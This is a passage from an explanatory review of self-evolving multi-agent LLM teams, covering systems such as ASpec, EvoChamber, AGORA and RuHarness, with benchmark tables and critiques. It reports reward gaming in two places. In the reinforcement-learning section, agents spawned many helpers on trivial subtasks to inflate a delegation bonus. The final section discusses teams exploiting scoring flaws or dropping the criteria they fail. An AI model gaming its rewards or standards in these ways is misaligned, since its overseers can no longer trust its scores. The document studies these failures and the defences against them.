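A larger roster can also make the lead agent fail tasks it used to solve. Ke and colleagues reran tasks the agent had already solved, this time with the later rosters. On the office tasks it now failed, its choice of specialists had changed by 25%, compared with 13% on the ones it still solved. The main reason was that it stopped calling specialists that had been part of its earlier success. Calling irrelevant new ones was a less common reason. Adding a citation verifier could similarly lead a researcher to neglect its requirement tracker, so a team should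 check its old specialists' work after adding a new one.

The headline figure for this forgetting, a relative drop of 34.7%, probably represents just a task or two. It comes from Agents' Last Exam, where the lead agent solved only about one task in twenty to begin with. The changes in delegation on the office tasks are better evidence.

EvoHarnessBench's roster only grows, and Ke and colleagues leave retiring specialists to future work. ASpec and EvoChamber both have rules for retiring them.

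### ASpec: settling the roster in advance

ASpec finds its specialists during a training period and then stops changing the roster. Vu, Ayyanar and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Stateful Specialization for Adaptive Agent Systems*, describe the process:

1. **Discovery.** A model called the architect works through practice questions. It can create a specialist, combine two into one or remove one. To create a specialist, it writes three versions of the job description, and a judge model picks the best.
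2. **Selection.** The system keeps up to five specialists, chosen for high average scores and for being different from one another.
3. **Cultivation.** The chosen specialists answer more practice questions. After each one, they write notes on what went wrong and what to do next time.

During discovery, the roster can hold at most twice the final number of specialists. Once it exceeds that limit, the architect must combine or remove some before creating more. In one example, the architect created a quantum mechanics specialist for a difficult question. Recent questions had mixed quantum mechanics with astrophysics, so it then merged the new specialist with an existing astrophysicist to make a theoretical physicist.

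After training, ASpec follows a policy called "retain-then-escalate". A small neural network compares the next question with the current team and either keeps the team or calls the architect to assemble a new one. The architect can only choose from the existing roster. ASpec keeps the team by default because each call to the architect takes a lot of compute.

In one case, the network kept a team with the theoretical physicist for a question about entangled quantum states. For a question about chemical reagents, it called the architect, which switched to a specialist in organic chemistry. It also made mistakes, such as keeping the physics team for another chemistry question, which the team got wrong.

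Vu and colleagues tested ASpec with Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, on 359 graduate-level science questions from a benchmark called GPQA:

| Version | Accuracy | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Full ASpec | 62.8% | $0.88 |
| No specialists | 57.4% | $2.26 |
| Specialists without their notes | 61.4% | $0.94 |
| One fixed team of all the specialists | 61.0% | $1.28 |
| New team for every question | 62.7% | $2.00 |
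| Keeps or replaces the team at random | 58.3% | $1.05 |

The plain model scored 56.3%. Without the specialists, the system gave about 19 fewer correct answers, the largest drop in the table. Removing them also raised costs, because the architect built large teams of general-purpose agents to try to compensate. The benefit of the notes is less certain, since it amounts to only five questions. The network that decides when to change the team clearly saves money, but it doesn't make the answers noticeably better than building a new team each time.

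The number of specialists also affected accuracy, which was 58.8% with only one and 60.9% with up to ten. Vu and colleagues suggest that ten specialists share the same practice questions, so each gets less practice and writes fewer useful notes. This is plausible, since the score for ten is close to the score without any notes. A research team with a dozen narrow checkers could have the same problem if it called each one only occasionally.

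These experiments support having a few specialists, but they don't test the rules for combining and removing them. Testing those rules would require a version in which the architect could create specialists but never merge or delete them. ASpec also can't respond to a weakness that appears after training. For example, if its users began asking about law, the architect could only rearrange its existing science specialists.

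### EvoChamber: rules for every tenth task

EvoChamber keeps changing its roster as it works. In the system that Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *EVOCHAMBER*, describe, 20 identical agents gradually become different as they work on different tasks. For each type of task, every agent has a competence estimate *q*, which starts at 0.5. After a task with reward *r*, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the estimate becomes

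$$q_{\text{new}} = 0.7\,q_{\text{old}} + 0.3\,r$$

An agent's score rises from 0.5 to 0.65, 0.76 and 0.83 if its team succeeds three times in a row. One failure then lowers it to 0.58, so recent results count heavily.

Three agents work on each task. The "anchor" has the highest competence estimate for that type of task. The "complement" is a good performer whose skills differ from the anchor's. The "scout" is chosen partly for its inexperience with such tasks. Its score includes a bonus proportional to 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of times it has done that type of task, so an agent that has never done one gets the largest bonus. This rule addresses the problem of unused specialists, since a new agent gets some work before it has a track record.

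Every ten tasks, EvoChamber applies four rules to the roster:

| Rule | Condition | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Fork | An agent's recent average is in the top 10% | Copies the agent and its memory, and rewrites the copy's description to stress its best subject |
| Merge | Two agents' skill profiles have a similarity above 0.95, and each has done at least ten tasks | Combines the agents and their memories |
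| Prune | An agent scores below 80% of the roster's average for at least ten tasks in a row | Deletes the agent and its memory |
| Seed | The roster falls below 15, or no agent has an affinity above 0.4 with a new type of task | Adds an agent with a suitable description and an empty memory |

These rules are much easier to audit than Meta-Team's undefined criterion of "persistent" weakness, but the condition for forking doesn't show whether the team needs another agent, because some agent is always in the top 10%. Pruning can also penalise agents for taking on hard tasks. In the main experiment, EvoChamber solved 64% of all the maths problems but only 33% of those from one difficult competition. If the problems arrived in mixed order, an agent that worked mostly on that competition could fall below the pruning threshold of about 51% even if it was the best on the roster at those problems.

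On 382 maths problems, using the small model Qwen3-8B, EvoChamber scored 63.9%, compared with 48.4% for the best competing system, 39.0% for a vote among five separate answers and 29.8% for a single agent. With the stronger GPT-4.1-mini, EvoChamber scored 79.6%, the best competitor 76.4% and the single agent 67.5%. EvoChamber costs about 3.6 times as much to run as a single agent.

The roster rules probably had little to do with this. After a failure or a disagreement, the three agents also compare their attempts, write down lessons and give them to agents that score below the median on that type of task. Zhang and colleagues call this step CoDream. On a stream of 600 tasks from six benchmarks, removing CoDream lowered the score from 87.1% to 76.3%. Without shared lessons, the changing roster therefore did worse than a single agent, which averaged about 82% on the same tasks. Choosing teams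 at random lowered the score only to 84.7%.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test a version without forking, merging, pruning and seeding. In a log of one run through the maths problems, the system added five agents to cover new types of task and pruned one. It did so after six poor results in a row, although the stated rule requires ten. A single removal in 382 tasks can't have had much effect on the score. Starting with 3 agents instead of 20 changed the result by about four problems.

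EvoChamber's task is also easier than a lead researcher's. Each problem comes with a label for its type, and the reward shows whether the answer was right. A research team has to work out which reports need a citation verifier, and a judge's scores are a much less reliable guide to whether the verifier helped.

### Training a model to delegate

All of the methods above leave the model's weights alone. Another remedy for specialists that sit idle or do pointless work is to train the lead agent to delegate well. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, do this with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Their agent can start copies of itself, give each one a subtask and combine the results, and the copies can do the same. The reward for each agent is

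$$R = s + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j$$

where *s* is the agent's success at its own task, from 0 to 1, *s<sub>j</sub>* is the success of its helper *j*, *n* is the number of helpers, and *λ* sets the size of the delegation bonus. An agent without helpers gets no bonus. If an agent succeeds, three of its four helpers succeed and *λ* is 0.4, its reward is 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3.

The bonus depends on the helpers' success rate because counting successes made training unstable. Counting successes would give the same agent 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.2, and ten more helpers with trivial jobs would raise its reward to 6.2. When Gandhi and colleagues tried this, the agent learned to start large numbers of helpers on easy, unnecessary subtasks. Each training step took longer and longer, and after about 40 steps the success rate fell sharply. Training stayed stable when the bonus used the success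 rate.

The better formula still doesn't measure whether a subtask was useful. In the example, ten trivial helpers would raise the reward from 1.3 to 1.37, and an agent that could easily work alone would get a higher reward by giving one helper a trivial job. Gandhi and colleagues used the bonus in only one of their three main experiments, where the agent needed an incentive to delegate. In the other two, they set *λ* to zero, and agents learned from whether they and their helpers completed their tasks.

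This worked well on tasks that divide naturally. In a crafting game, where making one item may require making several others first, the trained team solved 88% of the hardest tasks and a trained single agent solved 20%. On 50 difficult web research questions, the team scored 40% and the single agent 24%. But on the questions that both could answer, the team took about 18 times as long, because most of its subtasks had to wait for earlier ones to finish. Gandhi and colleagues didn't give the single agent the same amount of computation as the team.

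The helpers in these experiments are all copies of one model, so the agent never had to choose between different specialists, such as a citation verifier and a requirement tracker. The method also requires access to the model's weights, but someone building a team around a commercial model can still apply the lesson about counting. Praising the lead agent in reviews for using its specialists often will probably make it use them often, whether or not the reports improve.

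### Deciding whether to remove a specialist

Low use alone doesn't justify removing a specialist. If the lead agent never calls its citation verifier, the verifier may be unnecessary, or the lead agent may be failing to call it when needed. A reviewer can tell which by checking the citations in reports produced without the verifier. If they were sound, the role is probably not worth keeping. If many were bad, the team should first improve the verifier's description or add a rule requiring the lead agent to call it.

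A low average score isn't enough reason to remove a specialist either, as EvoChamber's pruning rule shows. A sensible lead agent calls its verifier mainly for reports with many doubtful claims, and those reports would tend to score badly with or without it. The fairest test is to run the same questions with and without the verifier. At Meta-Team's prices, doing this for 20 questions would cost about $36, plus the judge's fees. Because so few criteria cover references, 20 questions would reveal only a large effect on citations, so a team might need to repeat the test or check the cited pages directly.

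Merging two specialists is sometimes better than deleting one. If a requirement tracker and a citation verifier both read every finished draft, a single reviewer could do both jobs, and the lead agent would have one fewer agent to keep track of. But the merged agent would have a more crowded context.

When a team removes a specialist, it should keep the agent's files. EvoChamber deletes a pruned agent's memory, so if the same need returns, a new agent has to start from scratch. AGORA marks a role as deleted in its configuration, so the role would be simple to restore if its folder is still there. The team should also rerun a few tasks it used to solve, because EvoHarnessBench shows that adding agents can disrupt how a lead agent works, and removing one might do the same.

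## Does an evolved team beat a single agent? AGORA and other controlled tests

Hwang and colleagues built AGORA, a framework based on Meta-Team's public code, to test whether a self-evolving team's gains depend on which agents are in the team and how it makes decisions. A team that keeps removing specialists it doesn't need may end up as a single agent, and something close to this happened to the highest-scoring teams on two of the three benchmarks.

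### What AGORA varies

AGORA keeps Meta-Team's three levels of review and varies three other things. One is the mix of models. Hwang and colleagues built teams from a weaker Qwen model (Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507), a stronger one (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B), or both. In a mixed team, only the role that does the hardest part of the job, such as the web searcher on GAIA, gets the stronger model.

Another is what Hwang and colleagues call the structure of interdependence, which sets how agents share information and decide on changes to the team:

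| Structure | What agents tell each other in reviews | Who proposes changes to the team | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Every agent | Nobody, so every proposal goes forward |
| Collaboration | They share their methods freely | Every agent | Teammates, whose objections must not outnumber their support |
| Conformity | Little, and they defer to each other's self-assessments | The lead agent | The lead agent alone |
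| Competition | As little as possible, and they see how their scores compare | The lead agent | The lead agent, after reading teammates' reviews |

Under competition, the agent with the highest score also becomes the lead agent for the next round.

The third is how each agent learns. It can reflect on its own work, as in Meta-Team. It can use SkillOpt, which edits a document of skills and keeps an edit only if it clearly raises scores. Or it can use MemRL, which stores summaries of past attempts and learns which ones are worth retrieving.

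The three benchmarks are GAIA, LoCoBench and OfficeQA Pro, which tests calculations based on hard-to-find figures in US Treasury bulletins. Alone and without evolution, the weaker model scored 20.8, 54.5 and 2.7 on them, and the stronger model scored 51.7, 73.1 and 28.5. Hwang and colleagues combined three kinds of team, three ways of learning and the three benchmarks into 27 settings, then ran each setting under all four structures, for a total of 108 evolved teams.

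### How much evolution added

Without a social structure, evolution raised the score by more than 4.3 points in only four of the 27 settings. Those four gains, of 13.8 to 16.7 points, all went to teams made up entirely of strong agents. In the other 23 settings, the score fell in 11 and rose by at most 4.3 points in 12. In 17 of the 27 settings, the evolved team scored below a single strong agent that had evolved alone by the same method.

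With the right structure, results were much better. This table compares the strong agent evolved alone with the best evolved team:

| Benchmark | Way of learning | Strong agent alone | Best team | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Meta-Team | 52.5 | 63.3 | 10.8 |
| GAIA | SkillOpt | 49.2 | 74.2 | 25.0 |
| GAIA | MemRL | 53.3 | 60.8 | 7.5 |
| LoCoBench | Meta-Team | 76.4 | 86.5 | 10.1 |
| LoCoBench | SkillOpt | 74.4 | 87.2 | 12.8 |
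| LoCoBench | MemRL | 76.8 | 84.8 | 8.0 |
| OfficeQA Pro | Meta-Team | 31.2 | 36.0 | 4.8 |
| OfficeQA Pro | SkillOpt | 34.4 | 36.6 | 2.2 |
| OfficeQA Pro | MemRL | 29.0 | 35.5 | 6.5 |

These differences make teams look better than they are, because each "best team" is the highest scorer of 12, chosen using the same test scores that appear in the table. Someone building a team wouldn't know in advance which of the 12 to pick, and the winning structure changed from setting to setting.

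Hwang and colleagues report that the best of the three structures beat evolution without a structure in 24 of 27 settings. Even if structure made no difference, the best of three would win about three quarters of the time, or in about 20 settings. When the researchers compared the teams problem by problem, the best structure was significantly better in only 7 settings, and they note that even those tests are optimistic.

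Some of the advantage also existed before any evolution. On LoCoBench, the human-designed mixed team scored 80.5, already 4 to 6 points above the strong agent evolved alone. On OfficeQA Pro, the unevolved all-strong team scored 33.9, and the best evolved teams scored less than 3 points higher. GAIA is the only one of the three benchmarks where every unevolved team scored below the strong agent alone, so the best team's whole lead there appeared during evolution.

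Conformity with Meta-Team's way of learning is the AGORA condition closest to the original Meta-Team, where the lead agent alone decides on changes. The nine teams in this condition gained an average of 2.4 points over their unevolved versions, and only one gained more than 3.3. Hao and colleagues reported an average gain of 6.6 points, but with a much stronger model and on different benchmarks. The smaller gain therefore isn't a failed replication, though it does suggest that developers shouldn't expect the published gains from a team of small models.

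### When the ablest agent takes the lead

The 25-point difference came from a mixed team on GAIA. At the start, its lead agent was a planner running on the weak model. The planner had no search tools, so it passed every request to the web searcher, the only agent with the strong model. The team scored slightly lower than the strong agent alone and made 46.8 model calls per question, compared with 22.6 for the single agent.

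Under competition with SkillOpt, the web searcher took over as lead agent after the first round. In the next round, the team solved 16 of its 17 training questions, up from 10. On the test questions, the web searcher mostly worked alone. The finished team scored 74.2 and used an average of 1.38 agents and 19.4 model calls per question, fewer calls than the strong agent alone had needed.

The winner is close to a single agent, which makes this an odd win for teams. Hwang and colleagues argue that the web searcher did better than the same model evolved alone because it had learned from its teammates. The web searcher succeeded on 35 test attempts where the lone agent failed, and the reverse happened on only 5. Two of the web searcher's four proposed skill edits passed SkillOpt's test, while none of the lone agent's four did.

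The first comparison is convincing evidence that the web searcher ended up better, but the second is weak evidence about why. A useless edit would pass SkillOpt's test about a quarter of the time, so two or more of four useless edits would pass in about one case in four. The two agents also started with different instructions, and Hwang and colleagues don't report how well the web searcher would have led the team before it learned anything. Some of its advantage may come from the instructions that people wrote for it.

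The web searcher also replaced the planner as lead only narrowly. It had succeeded on 9 of its 16 validation problems (56%), and its closest rival on 10 of 20 (50%). If the web searcher had succeeded on one fewer, the two would have tied and the planner would have kept the lead for at least another round.

Choosing the lead agent by score often went wrong. The lead changed 20 times across the competition runs, and 13 of those changes promoted an agent that ran on the weak model. The rule has no minimum number of tasks, so an agent with one success in one attempt can outrank an agent with 15 in 20. This is how the file reader became the lead of an all-strong team on GAIA, although none of the questions in this version of the benchmark came with a file. With Meta-Team's learning method, a similar promotion left the team at 43.3, compared with 61.7 for evolution without a structure.

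Three of the promoted agents were verifiers that the teams had created. In a team of weak agents working on LoCoBench, the verifier became leader after succeeding on the only task it had been scored on. The team's final score was 28.3, down from 52.9 before evolution. This shows that a high score in a narrow role, especially on a handful of tasks, is a poor reason to put a specialist in charge, though it is little evidence of how useful the agent was as a verifier.

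Hwang and colleagues also showed how much the lead agent matters by replacing the weak model in the mixed GAIA team with a tiny one, Qwen3.5-2B. With that model, the lead agent often failed to submit an answer, and the team scored 3.3 even though its web searcher still used the strong model. After evolution, the team still scored below 6 in 11 of 12 conditions. In the remaining condition, the web searcher became the lead agent in the third round, and the team reached 65.8.

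Which role had a strong model mattered much more than how many roles had one. Before evolution, the GAIA team scored 48.3 with a strong model only in the web searcher role, 28.3 with one only in the planner role and 25.0 with one only in the answer writer role. Teams with strong models in two or three roles, including the web searcher, scored about 52. Putting a stronger model in the role that limits a research team might therefore improve the team more than adding another role.

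### The team that deleted its developer

The highest-scoring team on LoCoBench removed its main specialist. The team started with a planner, a developer and four readers, all running on the strong model. The planner split up the files, and the readers reported on them to the developer, which wrote the code. This arrangement scored 63.0, about 10 points below the strong agent alone, and 23.2% of its attempts hit the 15-minute time limit.

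Under conformity with SkillOpt, the team added a rule that the planner should write the code itself, and within two rounds it removed the developer agent. In the final test, the planner did all the work without calling the reader agents. Model calls fell from 73.3 to 18.3 per task, only 4.4% of attempts ran out of time, and the score rose to 87.2.

AGORA counts an attempt that runs out of time as a failure, so finishing on time explains much of this gain. Before evolution, the team succeeded in 82% of the attempts it finished. If that rate had stayed the same while time-outs fell to 4.4%, the score would have been about 78. By this estimate, roughly 15 of the 24 points came from finishing on time and the other 9 from better work.

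The readers helped more in the mixed team, where they ran on the weak model and the developer ran on the strong one. That team had a time-out rate of 5.4%, compared with 12.8% for the lone strong agent, and it scored 80.5 against 73.1 before either had evolved. Here too, the difference was mostly due to time-outs, since the success rate among finished attempts was 85% for the team and 84% for the lone agent. With a longer time limit, the lone agent might have done almost as well.

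Hwang and colleagues conclude that a team should keep its other members only where they remove a bottleneck. Consistent with this, teams whose scores rose more tended to have shrunk. Across all 108 evolved teams, the rank correlation between change in score and change in team size was −0.32, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no consistent relationship. On OfficeQA Pro, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance.

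Conformity, the structure that produced the 87.2, doesn't work for every model. When Hwang and colleagues repeated the LoCoBench experiment with two Mistral models, it lowered the all-strong team's score from 55.2 to 31.3. The Mistral teams grew from six roles to as many as eleven instead of shrinking, and under most structures more of their attempts ran out of time.

### How AGORA's gate works

The Mistral result is surprising because AGORA tests changes to a team before keeping them. At the end of each round, the current team and the changed team each attempt the same 20 validation problems. Suppose the current team has a success rate of *b* and the changed team solves *s* problems. The system reverts the changes if

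$$s < 20b \quad \text{and} \quad P(X \le s) \le 0.3, \qquad X \sim \text{Binomial}(20, b)$$

Here, *X* is the random number of problems that a team with a success rate of *b* would solve. If the current team solves 10 of the 20, an equally good team would solve 9 or fewer 41% of the time and 8 or fewer 25% of the time. The system therefore reverts the changes if the changed team solves 8 or fewer. For almost any starting score, it reverts them after a drop of two or more problems.

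Hwang and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.3 instead of the usual 0.05 because results on 20 problems are so noisy that a stricter test would rarely catch real harm. With a cut-off of 0.05, the system would revert a change only if the changed team fell to 5 successes or fewer, and the gate would catch a true fall from 50% to 40% only 13% of the time.

At 0.3, and taking 10 out of 20 as the current team's true success rate, the gate behaves as follows:

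| True success rate of the changed team | Chance that the gate reverts the changes |
|---|---|
| 60% | 6% |
| 50% (harmless change) | 25% |
| 45% | 41% |
| 40% | 60% |
| 30% | 89% |

So the gate reverts a quarter of harmless changes and misses 40% of the changes that lower the success rate from 50% to 40%. The current team's score also varies by chance, which makes the gate slightly less accurate. Re-running an identical team changes about a third of the outcomes. If those outcomes are equally likely to change either way, the gate probably reverts about 28% of harmless changes and misses about 42% of drops from 50% to 40%.

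The gate's errors add up over several rounds. If a team makes harmless changes in each of four rounds, the gate accepts all of them only about a third of the time. Small losses can also accumulate, because the gate compares each team only with the one just before it. It has a 59% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5 points, and it then compares the next team with the weakened one. This may partly explain why the Mistral team lost 24 points with the gate in place.

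AGORA allows at most two additions or removals of roles and two sets of edits per round, and the gate accepts or rejects them all together. It could keep a harmful citation verifier because the team's search instructions improved in the same round, or reject a useful one because of a bad rule. Testing one change at a time would avoid this, but each test takes another 40 attempts.

Even a gate this noisy is better than none, since it blocks most changes that would sharply lower the score and rarely rejects a real improvement. It would be least reliable when judging a specialist that affects only a small part of the score, such as a citation verifier on ResearchRubrics.

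### A prompt that favours new agents

Teams in AGORA may add agents partly because their instructions tell them to. The prompt for the lead agent's team-level review encourages active experimentation and favors adding or removing agents over editing rules. It calls a new agent with its own step budget "a more durable improvement than a new paragraph in the constitution". It also says that when verification is often missing, a verification agent is better than a rule reminding agents to verify.

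A team that follows this prompt and adds a verifier may not have discovered that it needs one, because people put the idea in the prompt, along with a reason to prefer a verifier to a new rule. AGORA's results give little support to that preference. Its score of 87.2 on LoCoBench came from adding a rule and deleting a role, and its 74.2 on GAIA came from changing the leader.

It isn't clear who first wrote the sentence about durability. Hwang and colleagues print the prompt as part of their own experiment code, which builds on Meta-Team's. The prompt's questions about team size, missing verification, idle agents and bottlenecks closely match those in Meta-Team's team-level review. The preference for new agents may therefore have come from Meta-Team too, though the resemblance doesn't prove it. If it did, it could also have influenced the lead researcher on ResearchRubrics.

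### One run per team and a 15-minute limit

Hwang and colleagues evolved each team only once. As with Meta-Team, a second run could have produced a quite different team, especially when one validation problem can decide who leads. The pattern across many settings is more reliable than any single score, including the 74.2 and the 87.2.

The time limit is a bigger problem for the comparison between teams and single agents. Every attempt has 15 minutes, however many agents take part, and up to six attempts share the same processors. A team with more active agents may slow down its own model calls and those of other attempts. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain some of the improvement seen when other agents stop working. On a commercial service with plenty of capacity, the extra agents would cost more but might cause less delay.

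AGORA also doesn't test a lead researcher that starts alone and recruits its own specialists. Its single agents can improve their instructions, skills or memories but can't create teammates. All three of its benchmarks have a definite test of success, whereas research reports are scored by a judge model that people only partly agree with.

### Single agents under the same conditions

A team may beat a single agent only because it does more work, so a fair comparison gives both the same resources. Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, built a framework called BenchAgent for this. They rebuilt six published multi-agent systems to use GPT-4.1, the same tools and the same scoring. The single agent could hand web searches to a helper but otherwise worked alone. Every system attempted 3,302 problems three times each, drawn from ten benchmarks in subjects including maths, coding,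 reading and instruction following.

| System | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.65% | 23,713 |
| EvoAgent | 79.70% | 30,037 |
| ChatEval | 74.94% | 103,023 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.69% | 32,987 |
| Jarvis | 69.32% | 8,654 |
| CAMEL | 68.59% | 7,725 |
| AutoGen | 67.89% | 11,635 |

Only EvoAgent, which evolves its agents' prompts, beat the single agent. It did so in all three runs, but nearly two thirds of its advantage came from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles, where it scored 94.58% and the single agent scored 78.33%. It scored lower than the single agent on five of the other nine benchmarks.

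The conditions weren't fully equal, because Fu and colleagues gave each run of the basic agent the same step limit, but a multi-agent system could start several runs. ChatEval used over four times as many tokens as the single agent and still scored lower, which is strong evidence against its design. Jarvis, CAMEL and AutoGen used at most half as many tokens as the single agent, so they might have done better with an equal number.

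On GAIA, the single agent answered 62 of 165 questions correctly with GPT-4.1. Three of the six systems did better, with Jarvis at 77 and the other two at 63 and 65. EvoAgent got 60. With Qwen3-32B, the single agent beat all six. Fu and colleagues ran each system only once on GAIA, so the smaller differences mean little.

Fu and colleagues compared the first answer from ChatEval's maths expert with the team's final answer on 371 school maths problems. The discussion corrected 6 wrong answers and made 36 right answers wrong. But on IFEval, which tests whether an answer obeys explicit instructions such as a word limit, ChatEval scored 85.33% and the single agent 63.08%, though ChatEval used almost 14 times as many tokens. A requirement tracker does a similar job, so the IFEval result is some indirect evidence that extra checking can help with stated requirements.

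A stricter approach is to give the single agent and the team the same number of tokens. Tran and Kiela did this in 2026 for the tokens that models use for thinking, and reported that single agents outperform multi-agent systems on multi-hop reasoning. Multi-hop questions require linking several facts, such as finding a book's author and then the author's birthplace, so a handoff between agents can easily break the chain.

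Other tasks are easier to divide. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) matched the total number of steps available to single agents and teams. On Finance Agent, a benchmark of financial analysis, every kind of team did better than the single agent, by 57% to 80.8%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, every kind did worse, by 2% to 15%. The work of writing a research report is only partly divisible, since agents can search for different facts in parallel but the facts still have to be connected.

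### Teams against independent attempts

Another way to test whether agents benefit from communicating is to compare a team with the same number of agents working separately, counting only the best result. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) ran this comparison with Qwen3.8-27B and gave every agent 12 hours.

Some of the results strongly favour teams. On Carleson Formalization, where agents write a mathematical proof that a computer can check, the best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0 out of 100, while the best of five teams of ten (50 agents in total) scored 45.8. On another task, KDA Chunk Forward, the average team of ten scored 13.1 and the best of 100 separate agents scored 11.8.

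But the benefit depended on the task and the size of the team. On Graph Node Classification, twenty teams of five did no better than 100 separate agents, while both teams of 50 got perfect scores. On Dabic Gravity Inversion, a single team of 100 did much worse than smaller teams. These tasks also take far longer than writing a report, so agents have more time to build on one another's discoveries.

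*AutoScientists* (2026) comes closer to testing whether agents should choose their own teams. Its agents form teams to run scientific experiments and can reorganise partway through. The researchers compared three kinds of fixed team on a measure where lower is better. Teams that people had set in advance scored 0.9833, teams the agents had agreed on scored 0.9806, and the exact starting teams from a full run scored 0.9794. Letting agents choose their teams seems to have helped only slightly.

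### A team that learns how to work together

The strongest evidence for learned teamwork comes from *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026). Pappu's earlier work, *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), had found that teams left to organise themselves scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member.

The newer system keeps the same three members but learns how they should work together. A strategy specifies who takes part in each phase of a discussion, each member's role and what information they share. One member reads the records of earlier discussions and proposes new strategies. If a strategy solves the problem it came from, the team tries it on five other training problems. The system keeps up to ten strategies and then makes no further changes. On a new problem, the team runs all of them, and one member chooses the best-supported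 answer.

One learned strategy let a team respond to a weakness without adding an agent. On graduate-level science questions, the team's discussions sometimes lost a correct idea that one member had raised at the start. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was reviewing the discussions, created the role of final auditor and took it on itself. The auditor compares the team's provisional answer with the members' original ones and restores any well-supported claim that the team overlooked.

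Pappu and colleagues trained one team on 15 maths problems and another on 25 science questions, then tested them on other problems:

| Method | Maths and physics | Knowledge and logic |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest member | 48.8% | 65.9% |
| Strongest member playing every role, with about the team's budget | 58.7% | 72.1% |
| Three copies of one model, using the learned strategies | 56.0% | 70.9% |
| Perfect choice among the members' separate answers | 59.0% | 79.6% |
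| The full team | 66.7% | 72.8% |

In maths and physics, the team beat its strongest member by 8 points when both had about the same budget. It also scored higher than always picking the best of the members' separate answers would have, so it must have solved some problems that no member had solved alone. In one such case, o3-mini found the right method but miscounted, DeepSeek-V3 corrected the count, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked the result.

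The advantage seems to come from combining different models. Three copies of o3-mini, following the same strategies, did slightly worse than one o3-mini playing every role. This matters for Meta-Team because all its agents run on the same model. A citation verifier might catch more errors if it ran on a different model from the lead researcher, though Pappu and colleagues didn't test research reports.

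The gains were also uneven. The team's lead over the single agent with the same budget was 17.5 points on one maths competition, 2.7 on another and zero on a third. In knowledge and logic it averaged only 0.7 points, which could easily be luck. Pappu and colleagues used only older models because newer ones solve most of these problems alone, which leaves little room for a team to improve.

To find a pattern in where teams helped, the researchers showed ten other models pairs of solutions from each of eight benchmarks, one right and one wrong, and measured how often these judges picked the right one. The easier the right solution was to recognise, the more the team improved on its strongest member, with a rank correlation of 0.90. This is based on only eight benchmarks, and the researchers didn't test whether making solutions easier to recognise would raise scores. But the explanation is plausible,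 because a correct idea helps a team only if the other members can tell it is correct. In knowledge and logic, the team produced at least one right answer to 87.9% of the questions but chose a right one for only 72.8%.

Many parts of a research report are hard to judge in this way. Two models may disagree about whether a synthesis is insightful, with no way to prove either one wrong. It is much easier to settle whether a page supports a specific figure once someone has found the passage, which is another reason for a citation verifier to return the passage with its verdict.

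## When the scoring goes wrong: outdated rubrics, gaming and lost safeguards

A self-evolving team tends to keep whatever raises its scores, including changes that exploit a flaw in the scoring or do harm that the scores don't measure. Even a sound rubric can become a poor guide as the team improves.

### Rubrics that fall behind

Suppose a lead researcher often leaves figures uncited, then adds a citation verifier that fixes this. Every report now passes the criteria on uncited figures, so those criteria no longer help distinguish good reports from better ones or choose the next specialist. People can refresh a rubric by hand, as DRACO's creators did for tasks that proved too easy. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes RuHarness, which refreshes its criteria automatically while it improves an agent's scaffold.

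RuHarness uses these criteria only to diagnose faults. The benchmark's own evaluator decides whether the agent succeeded, and that evaluator never changes. Each round has five steps:

1. The agent attempts the evolution set. A model looks for faults that recur in the failed runs and turns them into criteria.
2. A judge model that doesn't know which runs succeeded marks each criterion as satisfied, violated or not applicable.
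3. The system rejects new criteria that are inapplicable in more than 80% of runs, that no failed run violates, or that nearly every run violates.
4. It ranks the active criteria by how well they account for the current failures and picks the top ten.
5. The model proposes up to three new scaffolds aimed at those faults. The system tries them on separate validation tasks and keeps the best one if it beats the current scaffold by more than 5 points.

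One part of the ranking is discrimination, which compares how often failed and successful runs violate a criterion:

$$D = \frac{a}{a+b} - \frac{c}{c+d}$$

Here, *a* failed runs violate the criterion and *b* satisfy it, while *c* successful runs violate it and *d* satisfy it. In an invented example, the criterion is that the agent must open a full document before relying on it. At first, 12 of 20 failed runs and 3 of 20 successful runs violate it, so *D* is 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45. After a change to the scaffold, 1 of 16 failed runs and 1 of 24 successful runs violate it, and *D* falls to about 0.02. The criterion drops down the ranking, and one for a more current fault takes its place. RuHarness keeps monitoring inactive criteria and reactivates one if at least 15% of runs violate it again.

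In one sequence on web search tasks, the first criterion was much like this one. By the ninth round, RuHarness required the agent to fill in a table showing the evidence for each part of the question. This is close to a requirement tracker, but it was an instruction to the same agent.

The table shows average scores over five kinds of task with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B:

| Version | Evolution set | Held-out set |
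|---|---|---|
| Unevolved agent | 54.6 | 44.2 |
| Evolves without a rubric | 57.1 | 45.8 |
| Evolves with a fixed rubric | 56.5 | 44.4 |
| Updates the rubric but doesn't pick out the top ten criteria | 59.1 | 49.0 |
| Full RuHarness | 62.4 | 53.7 |

The best competing method scored 49.2 on the held-out set. Chen and colleagues conclude from the third row that an outdated rubric can be worse than none, but the evidence is thin. The fixed rubric beat having no rubric on three of the five kinds of task. Its average was lower because of the other two, where it solved about five fewer of 50 tasks and seven fewer of 86. The evidence for updating the rubric is stronger, because the full system beat the fixed-rubric version on all five. A closer analysis of one kind of task also found that the fixed criteria explained fewer of the agent's failures as the rounds went on.

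### Letting a system influence its own standard

A team that could rewrite its own scoring criteria could raise its score by dropping the ones it fails. RuHarness guards against this with an unchanging evaluator and separate validation tasks. But the diagnosis will also tend to miss anything the evaluator can't detect, because a new criterion becomes active only if violating it makes failure more likely.

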